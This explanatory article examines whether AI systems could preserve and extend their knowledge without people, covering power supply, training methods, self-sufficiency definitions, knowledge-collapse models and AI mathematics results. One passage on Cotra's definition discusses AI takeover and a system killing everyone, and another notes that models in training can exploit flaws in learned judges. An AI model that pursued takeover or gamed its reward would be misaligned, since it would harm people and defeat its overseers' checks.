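# Whether AI systems could keep and renew their knowledge and abilities without human societies

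## What it means for AI to do without human societies

People write most of the text from which artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn, and they build and run the chips, power plants and data centres that the systems need. For AI to do without human societies, the hardware would have to keep working without people, and the systems would have to keep what they know, pass it on and learn more on their own.

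If every human disappeared tomorrow and the data centres were still running, electricity would probably fail first. In *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, written for the question-and-answer site The Straight Dope, an engineer writing as SDStaff Una estimated how long each type of North American power plant would keep running. Coal plants hold roughly 8 to 24 hours of fuel in bunkers that bulldozers refill, and their operators have to answer a critical alarm every one to three hours. Many of these plants would shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas plants would last as long as the pressure in their pipelines, perhaps one to three days, nuclear plants a few days to a week, and hydroelectric plants days or weeks. But early failures would spread through the grid that connects the plants, and the engineer guessed that most of the United States and Canada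 would lose power within 24 hours.

That informal estimate dates from when coal supplied about half of American electricity, and a grid with a different mix of power sources would fail on a different schedule. There is less doubt about how the grid would fail. Nuclear and coal plants have fail-safe switches that shut them down when nobody is monitoring them, as the writer Alan Weisman explained in Scientific American's *An Earth Without People*.

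Data centres would then fall back on batteries, and after that on diesel. Most operators still rely on diesel generators for standby power, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). Certification under the industry's Tier standard requires at least 12 hours of fuel, according to European Data Centre Association's *Data Centres Fuel Storage* (2020), and Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) gives a figure of up to 48 hours. With a day of grid power first, a well-stocked site would run for about three days. The exceptions would be sites near a working dam, or on a small local grid with solar panels, batteries and automatic controls, which could run untended for days, weeks or possibly years, according to National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013).

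To keep everything running without people, machines would have to do all the work people did, from answering alarms to making spare parts. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies this would require, including self-diagnosis, spare parts supply, finding and processing raw materials, and communication between machines. Yamakawa compiled the list partly from a chatbot's answers and had chatbots rate the difficulty of each item, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

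### Four tasks

A power supply keeps an AI system running but does not ensure that the system will retain its knowledge. Keeping and renewing knowledge involves four separate tasks: preserving it, passing it to successors, gaining new knowledge, and rebuilding what has been lost. A system can manage one of these tasks and fail at another.

Yamakawa points out that AI software is easy to duplicate and store almost independently of any particular hardware, but needs some hardware to do anything. For example, a disk in a vault can preserve a complete copy of an AI system, but it passes nothing on until a working computer loads it.

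AI systems that can pass on knowledge may not be able to add to it. Agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction, can already instruct other agents and leave them notes. But Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, argued in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that teams of these agents would probably get stuck within weeks if left alone with all of AI research. She added that this was not entirely obvious.

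The reverse failure, gaining knowledge without preserving it, is also common. An agent may discover halfway through a job that a server rejects files above a certain size. If the session ends with no record of this, the next agent starts without knowing it. In a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, even where they beat human experts at single, self-contained tasks.

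Good records may not be enough to rebuild a lost ability. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry vanishes while the machines, the textbooks and the rest of humanity remain. He thought it quite possible that restarting the factories would take decades, because so much of what the workers knew was never in the books. His case is a conjecture about people rather than AI systems, but it illustrates how an archive can survive intact while the ability it describes is lost.

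### Where an AI system keeps its knowledge

The core of a current system is a neural network, a large mathematical function built from layers of simple connected units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that when the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections so that it does better. These strengths, called weights, hold what the network has learned. A fact such as the boiling point of water is spread across many weights rather than stored in one, which is part of why the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. This hardly matters for preservation, because a computer can copy the weights exactly without anyone understanding them. It matters more for repair or revision, because nobody can correct a fact by simply editing a line in a file.

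A model's weights do not change in ordinary use. Anything newer than its training has to come from outside the weights, most obviously from stored documents and code. These include files the system can search, programs it can run, and the data and software its developers used to train it. Without the training data and software, a surviving model could still answer questions, but its successors would have to be made another way.

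Agents also store knowledge in notes, such as a list of what they have tried or instructions for the next agent. Notes are easy to read and change, but their quality depends on the judgement of the agent that wrote them, and a later agent has to find them and recognize that they apply.

The remaining knowledge lies outside computers, in the practices of people and firms. Lee's example was the thousands of workers in Taiwan who know that a particular machine needs particular settings to avoid a certain fault. The engineers who run large AI training jobs have similar knowledge, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists specialised labour, along with data and computing power, among the things AI developers need. Firms also have reasons to keep important information secret. An AI system could therefore have read everything public about how to make AI and still lack much of the method.

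### How training works

Training begins with text, most of it written by people. The model predicts the next word or part of a word in a passage, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more likely. Repeating this across an enormous collection of books, web pages and code stores in the weights much of the language, facts and methods that people have written down.

Developers then usually show the model a much smaller set of worked examples, each with a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that human experts typically write the reasoning. Next, during reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives scores and becomes more likely to do what scored well.

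Where a program can do the scoring, the procedure is short enough to write out, and *ReSyn* (2026) gives it in a standard form. For a question Q the model writes several candidate answers, a₁ to a_G. A verifier V, meaning anything that can tell a good output from a bad one, gives each answer a reward:

r_i = V(a_i), which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

The training step then changes the weights to make answers like the correct ones more probable and answers like the wrong ones less so. Say the model makes eight attempts at an algebra problem and three succeed. The next version will be more likely to repeat whatever those three had in common. If all eight fail, there is no success to reinforce, so the model may learn nothing from a harder problem until it can solve it at least occasionally. How much a model can gain this way therefore depends on what it could nearly do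 beforehand. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence that this kind of training may work less by adding new knowledge than by activating abilities the model already had.

Some verifiers are much more trustworthy than others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact answer checkers, compilers, software tests and proof checkers, as well as learned judges, which are themselves models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that developers prefer a fixed program where one is available because it returns the same score every time and needs very little computation, whereas a learned judge only approximates what people want, and the model in training can exploit its flaws. Programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness, so developers train a judge on human preferences instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes current recipes that combine this with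 worked examples and automatic checks. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on checkable tasks a "bottleneck of verifiability".

Some training methods need no answer key. *CPMobius* (2026) describes one in which the model answers the same question many times and the training program treats the most frequent answer as correct. This removes a human input but measures only how often the model's answers agree, so if the model makes the same mistake nine times in ten, the program rewards the mistake.

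Synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model, raises the same issue. In an early method called STaR, a model wrote out its reasoning on problems with known answers, and the developers trained it further on the attempts that reached the correct answer. The known answers provided a check from outside the model. Without such a check, repeatedly training models on other models' output can lead to model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety over successive generations of models.

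### What people supply today

The table sets out what current systems take from people and the point at which each input would be missed if it stopped.

| Input | What people do now | When its absence would tell |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Supply fuel, answer alarms, balance the grid | Within hours or days |
| Repair | Find faults, fit spare parts, maintain buildings | As parts fail |
| Chips | Mine the materials, make the wafers, run the factories | When working chips run short |
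| Text | Write about the world and about their own work | When there is something to learn that nobody has recorded |
| Feedback | Compare answers, label examples | In training on tasks that no program can check |
| Task design | Choose the problems and decide what counts as success | When a model has mastered the existing problems |
| Evaluation | Judge whether a new model is fit to replace the old one | At each replacement |

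*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) drew attention to the easily overlooked work of people who label images, annotate data and step in when an automated system fails, and argued that AI would cease to function without them. Automatic verifiers have since taken over part of the scoring in mathematics and programming. Evaluation has been harder to automate because test results do not reliably predict how a model will perform in real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. So far, it has been people who noticed the difference.

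Nobody appears to have counted the workforce behind all seven rows. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and said she would like someone to map the whole chain and track the number over time.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defined AI self-sufficiency in a way that could in principle be tested. An AI population is a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure they need, including chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots to build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if the systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She proposed this concept to replace "artificial general intelligence", a term people use so loosely that they can disagree about whether it has already arrived.

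Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency covers what people have built as well as what AI systems are able to do. A system could be clever enough to run every power plant in the world through robots, while human crews still run the plants because nobody has bought the robots. If the crews died, the power might fail before the system could build its robots. By Cotra's definition, the system was never self-sufficient, though she allows that it might find some creative way out.

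Cotra's definition depends on investment and regulation as well as on what AI can do, and she counts this as an advantage. She expects companies to automate the whole chain quickly once AI can do the work, and a definition based on ability alone would hide her disagreement with people who expect a slow rollout. The definition also suits her work on whether AI systems could take over the world. A system that killed everyone while it still needed power-plant crews would bring about its own end too, and robots that had been designed but not built would not prevent that.

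In her later post, Cotra marked three milestones on the long stretch between full dependence and self-sufficiency, based on how much output a sector would lose without its humans or without its machines. A sector reaches adequacy when losing all its humans would reduce output by less than 100%, so that machines alone could make at least some progress. It reaches parity when losing all its machines would reduce output more than losing all its humans. It reaches supremacy when removing all the humans would increase output.

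Farming shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors, weeders and tillers, but they would fall by 100% without people, because the machines would sit idle. So M is very high, but agriculture still falls short of adequacy. The two shares need not add up to 100%, since people and machines make each other more productive. Chess is at the opposite extreme. Cotra notes that a human partner no longer helps a chess program when the goal is to win as many games as possible per dollar.

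She applies the thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power plants. Adequacy in production would still fall short of self-sufficiency. In a made-up example, machines on their own make 1,000 chips a year, and a tenth of all chips in use fail each year. The stock would shrink or grow towards 10,000 and stay there, however many chips people had left behind. That might keep a small population of AI systems running, but not a growing one.

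The demands depend as much on how long the systems must last as on how many there are. To run for some months, a site needs a steady source of energy and enough spare parts, and its knowledge need only be preserved. Over decades, hardware wears out and must be replaced, and the surroundings decay as well. Weisman reported that workers in New York pumped 13 million gallons of water out of the subway even on a dry day, and that major roads would begin to crack within months of the crews' disappearance. Damage to roads matters because spare parts are delivered on them. Over decades, the systems would also need successors that could still do the work, and would have to recover any skills that had lapsed.

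Cotra's definition requires indefinite growth, which is more demanding still. A population of AI systems could at first grow on its existing hardware by making its software more efficient or training smaller models to do the same work. Once those savings ran out, it would have to mine and build more, generate more power, find substitutes as fuels and ores became scarce, and cope with the heat and pollution from its own industry. It might also have to guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this growth to require new science and technology, eventually far beyond anything people have worked out.

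## The view that AI draws its knowledge from human societies

New science has always been the work of people, and some researchers doubt that current AI is the right kind of thing to take over that work. They see a large model, trained on a vast collection of text or images, as a way for people to use what other people know. In this view it resembles a library, which gives people access to books but doesn't write new ones.

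### Models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to two groups of earlier inventions. Writing, print and internet search let people use information that others have created. Markets, bureaucracies and elections also condense information. A price, for instance, lets a buyer respond to a copper shortage without knowing that a mine has flooded. The price is useful because it leaves out most of the detail, but nobody can recover all of that detail from it.

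A large model does both jobs by giving people access to an enormous body of human writing and condensing that writing into patterns from which it can produce new text on request. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, defines a cultural technology as one that changes the way ideas pass from mind to mind. By this definition, printing is a cultural technology but steam power is not, even though it transformed societies. Shalizi thinks language models are also a cultural technology, as a new form of information retrieval.

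A technology for passing on ideas needs people to supply them. Besides the text, Farrell and colleagues point to the tens of thousands of people who rate models' answers during training and the users whose questions draw out useful information. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

Farrell and colleagues argue that large models, unlike people, cannot find things out. People perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their ideas when the evidence goes against them and set themselves new goals. A large model produces text that is probable given its training, with no conception of whether the text is true. They do not expect more data and computing power to change this.

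That description fits the first stage of training better than the later ones. A model that is rewarded only when its program passes a test learns from the test result rather than from how often people use particular phrases. This gives it only narrow contact with the world, and people usually wrote the test, but a wrong answer fails even if it sounds plausible.

Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not find things out, since human brains do, though they judged existing attempts very far from human abilities. Farrell has largely kept to this position. In a post reproduced in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), he granted that models had improved on various measures in the five months since the article. His later work with Shalizi, *AI as Social Technology*, still treats it as a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents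 in the making.

### Tests of imitation and innovation

Gopnik had already tested part of this claim with two other psychologists in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023). They distinguish imitation, which passes on existing knowledge and skills, from innovation, which produces new ones through contact with a changing world. A culture needs innovation to produce anything worth copying, and imitation so that each person doesn't have to rediscover everything.

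Their main test posed problems in which the usual tool was missing. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot is the right choice because tracing around its bottom makes a circle. A companion test asked which of the same objects went best with the compass, and there the right answer was the ruler. A system that had learned only which things people mention together should do well on the companion test and badly on the main one.

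Yiu and colleagues tested 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave the models each problem six times, once for each order of the three choices, because the order sometimes affected the answer. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Participants | Choosing the associated object (imitation) | Choosing a working substitute (innovation) |
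|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Every model did worse at finding a substitute than at spotting the association, while adults showed the opposite pattern. Text-davinci-003 had the lowest score, 8.9%, which is far below chance, so it systematically chose a wrong object. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

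*Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) disputes how much the gap between GPT-4 and the children proves. The children trailed the adults by 10.5 percentage points, more than the 9.3 by which GPT-4 trailed the children, yet Yiu and colleagues did not conclude that children struggle with tool innovation.

Another series of experiments used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. Sometimes one block of the right kind is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. The machine and the word "blicket" are made up, so nobody can solve the puzzle by remembering how it works. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks. The researchers then described the children's trials to several language models in words and asked which blocks were blickets, but the models failed to infer the rule. The comparison was not quite equal, because the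 children had chosen their own experiments and the language models could only read about them. But two reinforcement learning programs that had practised on every possible rule also did poorly compared with the children.

These results date from 2023 and are weak evidence of the limits of current systems. Even within the tool test, scores ranged from 8.9% for one OpenAI model to 75.9% for another. If a later model passed, the result would also be hard to interpret, because the problems are now on the internet and may be in its training data. Yiu and colleagues had already found that some models cited the team's own published papers as the source of their answers. A fair repeat would need new problems and let the models do their own experiments.

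### Intelligence stored in civilisation

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, argued in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* against the idea that an AI system could repeatedly improve its own design until it far surpassed people. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's summary that human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in civilisation. In Chollet's view, a brain is one component of a much larger system that includes the body, tools, other people and culture, and that has been improving itself for a long time.

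An engineer who designs a bridge, for example, relies on tables of steel strengths, design software, building codes and firms that know how to pour concrete. Doubling the engineer's intelligence would not double the rate at which good bridges are built. Chollet thought the environment, not the brain, was the current bottleneck. Farrell and colleagues doubt that large models are minds at all, but Chollet's argument would apply even to a brilliant artificial mind if it were cut off from everything around it.

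In a later interview on the podcast Mindscape, Chollet argued that large language models will never be truly intelligent in the usual sense, but that other approaches to AI might produce systems that are. His objection applies only to large language models and leaves open whether a better kind of system would still need a civilisation around it.

Access to a civilisation cannot be the whole explanation of intelligence, since a dog that lives near a university's libraries and laboratories doesn't learn chemistry. If much of human ability lies in books, tools and software, as Chollet suggests, machines could inherit a good deal of it, because those things would outlast the people who made them. The part that lies in people's working habits and relationships would disappear with them.

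### The argument step by step

Neither Chollet nor Farrell and colleagues set out to predict what would happen to AI if people disappeared. But their claims fit together into an argument about it:

1. A large model's knowledge is a compressed version of what people have recorded.
2. People keep that record useful by adding new findings, testing old ones and correcting mistakes.
3. The world keeps changing, so a record that nobody maintains becomes less accurate.
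4. AI systems cannot take over the maintenance.
5. Without people, therefore, what AI systems know would go stale.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that AI systems cannot take over maintaining the record of knowledge. If they could make and check new observations, the record would stay current no matter who had started it.

Without people, the record would also go out of date in fewer areas than the argument suggests. Human laws, prices, fashions and slang would stop changing, because people are what change them. But rivers would still shift course, pumps would corrode and bacteria would evolve. A self-sufficient AI population would have to keep track of such changes wherever they affected its power plants, mines and factories.

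### Whether people are contributing less

Some evidence suggests that people add less to the public record once AI can answer their questions. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) compared Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, with four similar sites whose users were less likely to turn to ChatGPT. Two covered programming for users in Russia and China, and two covered mathematics. A general loss of interest in such sites should have affected all five.

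The data included 58 million Stack Overflow posts and ran to early June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Activity there fell significantly over those months. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) puts the documented fall in public knowledge sharing on the site at 25%. Wikipedia seems to show a similar pattern. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, cite research that found people read and wrote articles less in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

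The number of posts can fall without a loss of knowledge. Many questions on such a site repeat older ones, and the public loses nothing when a programmer takes one of those to a chatbot. It does lose when someone solves a new problem but no longer writes up the solution. Post counts alone cannot distinguish the two cases. AI developers evidently still valued what programmers wrote. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) cites an agreement between OpenAI and Stack Overflow to bring more of programmers' knowledge into ChatGPT.

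These studies show that people's contributions respond to AI. They do not test whether AI systems could replace those contributions.

### How knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how such a decline could reinforce itself. In their model, a good decision combines general knowledge, such as how a disease works, with knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who study their own case gain some of both kinds of knowledge. What they learn about the case benefits them directly, while the small amount they add to general knowledge mostly benefits others.

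The model then adds AI that gives accurate advice on particular cases. This gives people less reason to study, so they add less to general knowledge. The model assumes that knowledge of a case is useless without general knowledge, so as general knowledge shrinks, studying becomes less rewarding and people study even less.

The stock of general knowledge, X, measures how precisely the community knows a changing fact about the world. It is 1 divided by the variance of the community's error, so a higher X means smaller errors. From one period to the next it follows this rule:

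1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λEₜ) + Σ²

Here E is the total effort people put into learning, λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes in one period.

As a made-up example of the rule, suppose the stock X is 5, people's learning adds 5 each period, and Σ² is 0.1. Learning raises the stock to 10 and change in the world brings it back to 5, so it holds steady from one period to the next. If people stop learning, 1/X grows by 0.1 every period. The stock falls to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2, and after ten periods it is about 0.8. It falls because the world changes and the same knowledge becomes a worse guide to it, even though nobody has forgotten anything.

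Whether the stock of general knowledge falls to zero depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 1% cut in the reward for learning reduces effort by about 4%. Above that value, collapse is a stable outcome, and a community that starts with too little general knowledge moves towards it. If AI advice is also accurate enough, every community eventually collapses. Below 4, collapse is not a stable outcome, but more accurate advice still lowers the long-run stock.

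In this model, better pooling of what people learn always helps, whereas more accurate AI advice eventually makes people worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider rules that would deliberately make the advice less accurate. Pooling is less clearly beneficial when AI does it. Using a related model, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that an AI system that combines people's knowledge cannot reliably improve learning if it updates too quickly, and that specialised local systems do better than a single global one.

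The knowledge-collapse model is theoretical, and critics have challenged its assumptions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends, and that earlier technologies raised similar fears. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical cohorts with no overlap between generations, which leaves out grandmothers. Robbins argues that including them would change the results about when knowledge is stable.

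For AI without people, the most important assumption is that only people produce general knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* disputes this too, and Acemoglu and colleagues relax it themselves in an extension of the knowledge-collapse model. They let machines add their own flow of new information, S, to the stock:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λEₜ + S) + Σ²

With any positive S, general knowledge no longer falls to zero. The people in this version never stop learning altogether, but setting their effort to zero gives a rough picture of a world without them. In the example above, machines that added 5 units per period would keep the stock at 5, as people did, and machines that added only 0.5 would keep it at 2.

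The difficulty is producing information that counts towards S. Acemoglu and colleagues think machines can do this where something checks their output automatically, as in games, searches for faster algorithms and formal proofs. Where checking is slow or expensive, they expect models to recycle their own output, which can lead to model collapse.

The subjects that AI systems can check most easily are often the ones that change least. The rules of Go and arithmetic stay the same, so a record of them hardly goes out of date. Software is a partial exception, since it changes constantly and a computer can still run a program to see whether it works. Pumps corrode and bacteria evolve, but a person or machine has to examine them to find out how they have changed.

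### Whether the pupil still needs the teacher

The best reply to this argument is that knowledge need not keep depending on its original source. A chemist may learn everything from textbooks and then make discoveries that the textbook writers never imagined. Likewise, AI systems may have started with human writing and still be able to do without it later. A program has already mastered Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

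The reply answers arguments that infer permanent dependence from the history of training, but it is a weaker answer to Chollet. The chemist no longer needs a teacher but still relies on instrument makers, suppliers and colleagues who repeat the experiments and find the mistakes. If most of the ability to discover things lies in that network, AI systems would have to replace the network as well as match its most talented members. But Chollet's summary does not require every part of the network to be human. Farrell and colleagues themselves suggest building "society-like" groups of models that debate one another, although they intend these groups as a tool for people to use.

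To answer the reply, defenders of the view need to identify some part of maintaining knowledge that machines would need for their own purposes but could not do even with sensors, laboratories and plenty of time. Two candidates are choosing which questions are worth asking and noticing that a test measures the wrong thing. A list of what current models get wrong is not enough, because later models may get it right.

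Researchers could test this view by giving AI systems instruments and the existing human record, cutting off all new human writing and advice, and having the systems predict something that keeps changing, such as the wear on a set of machines or the spread of a crop disease. If their predictions grew steadily worse over several years while those of human specialists did not, that would support the claim that AI systems continue to depend on human societies. If the systems kept pace with the specialists, their knowledge would still have come from human societies, but they would no longer need those societies to keep it up to date, at least in that field.

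## The view that machines can learn from their own experience

An AI system that forecast the wear on its machines, measured the actual wear and corrected its next forecast would be learning from its own experience rather than from human writing. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect AI to learn mostly this way. Their paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), predicts that data from AI systems' own activity will eventually far exceed the human data used today.

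### Experience and reward

Silver and Sutton use "experience" to mean data that an agent generates by acting on its environment and observing what follows. An agent gains experience of baking when it sets the oven, measures the result and changes the temperature next time, whereas a chatbot that has read a million accounts of baking has human data. They want an agent's experience to continue for years without a break, so that it can correct in its third year a mistake it made in its first.

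Silver and Sutton give several reasons why human data can take AI only so far. Developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will. A theorem that nobody has proved isn't in any text. And when people score a model's answers, training cannot reward an idea that the scorers don't appreciate. Silver and Sutton say that a model trained to reason from the human thought of 5,000 years ago would have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each stage by running experiments, and they argue that machines would have to do the same.

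People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, so human scoring does not limit a model to what people can do. It is more limiting when an expert has to judge a plan before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton criticise this practice and would replace it with grounded rewards, which are scores based on the consequences of an action. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was dry is providing a grounded reward, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will fail is prejudging it.

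A grounded reward can therefore still come from a person, and an agent that learns entirely from experience can depend on people for all of that experience. Without people, there would be no more sales, exam results or reports about cakes. Measurements of strength, energy use and error rates would remain, and those are the ones that matter for keeping machines running.

The design Silver and Sutton sketch still involves people. A neural network combines measurements into a reward according to what the user wants. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the combination if the user is dissatisfied. AI systems without people would need another source of goals.

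### How AlphaZero learned

The best-known example of learning without human data is AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, without studying any human games. Its developers gave it the rules, which specify the legal moves and who has won, and a neural network with random weights. The program then improved through self-play, repeating four steps:

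1. **Evaluation.** For each position, the network produces a probability p for every legal move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
2. **Search.** The program uses the rules to try out sequences of moves, concentrating on those that the network rates highly or that it has examined little so far. The share of the search that goes to each move gives a new and usually better set of probabilities, π.
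3. **Play.** The program chooses a move using π, and continues for both sides until the rules settle the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
4. **Update.** Training changes the weights to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.

Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the update reduces this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The left-hand term is the squared error in the predicted result. The sum is over the legal moves a. For a given π, the right-hand term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search.

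Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 10%, but the search finds that it works and devotes 60% of its effort to it. The update then moves the network's probability towards 60%. In a similar position later, the search starts from a better guess and can look further ahead. The network keeps improving because it learns from the results of its own search, which plays slightly better than the network alone.

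This judgement made AlphaZero's search very selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it beat, searched 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, explains that the original AlphaGo first learned from databases of human games because nobody had found good rules of thumb for Go. Later versions used only self-play and became stronger.

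Games are the easiest case because the rules describe everything that can happen. A simulated game of Go is a real game of Go, it takes few resources, and nobody can dispute the result. The opponent is also always about as strong as the player, so the player has both wins and losses to learn from. A corroding pump is harder to learn from because nobody has a complete set of rules for corrosion, a test may take months, and the pump may fail for some other reason. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of AlphaZero's kind did not progress from simulations to open-ended problems. They expect newer agents to do so by combining this way of learning with the breadth that models gained from human data.

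### What can correct a machine's mistakes

Outside games, corrections usually take longer to get as the subject gets closer to the physical world. The times in this table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Source of correction | Time per check | How it can mislead | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game rules | Seconds or less | Hardly at all | The rules, once |
| Proof checkers | Seconds to hours | The formal statement may differ from the intended one | The checker, once, and many of the problems |
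| Program tests | Seconds to hours | The tests may miss a fault | Many of the tests, and a description of what the program should do |
| Simulators | Seconds to days | The simulated world may differ from the real one | The simulator, and measurements to keep it accurate |
| Physical experiments | Hours to years | Samples vary and instruments drift | Samples, supplies, repairs and much of the handling |

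Feedback that costs more is not always less reliable. A simulator with a wrong equation gives the same wrong answer every time, while even a noisy experiment involves the real material. Silver and Sutton give the example of an agent that looks for stronger materials and is rewarded according to a simulator's estimate of strength. It might find a material that appears strong only because of an error in the simulator, and somebody would have to make a sample and pull it apart to find out. Silver and Sutton propose that agents keep their own model of the world and continually correct it from observation, but that also requires instruments.

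Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent discoveries by AI systems have come from fields where results can be verified relatively quickly, such as mathematics. It adds that checking results in the life sciences is more complex and expensive.

### Mathematics with and without a proof checker

In mathematics, a computer can easily check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. According to Silver and Sutton, it then produced 100 million more by trying out proofs and having a checker test them.

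Claims without such a check have been less dependable. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing papers that contained the solutions, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported. A few months later, OpenAI tried a set of research-level problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review.

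By August 2026, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had produced results on ten math problems that had been open for at least a decade. The proofs were machine-checked in Lean, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported that they left no step unproven. People still prepared the manuscripts, with the model's help, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

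On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger and less thoroughly checked collection of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

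One such error was found within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit caught the mistake, while Infobae credits outside experts. Who caught it matters because AI systems without people would have no outside experts to check their work, and an uncaught error would spread to every result built on it.

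Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

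Some manuscripts were also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. When she asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, its reply called the result a serious hallucination. The reply doesn't settle whether the proof is wrong, because asking one model about another's argument is no substitute for using a proof checker.

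A model can do much of the work of writing a Lean proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI reported 88 hours of work on its claimed solution of a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 hours on formalising and verifying it. If other problems are similar, AI systems could check most of their own mathematics with a modest amount of extra time. Without people, they would have good reason to do so, because no one else would read the mathematics they left unchecked.

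### An enzyme system found in a database

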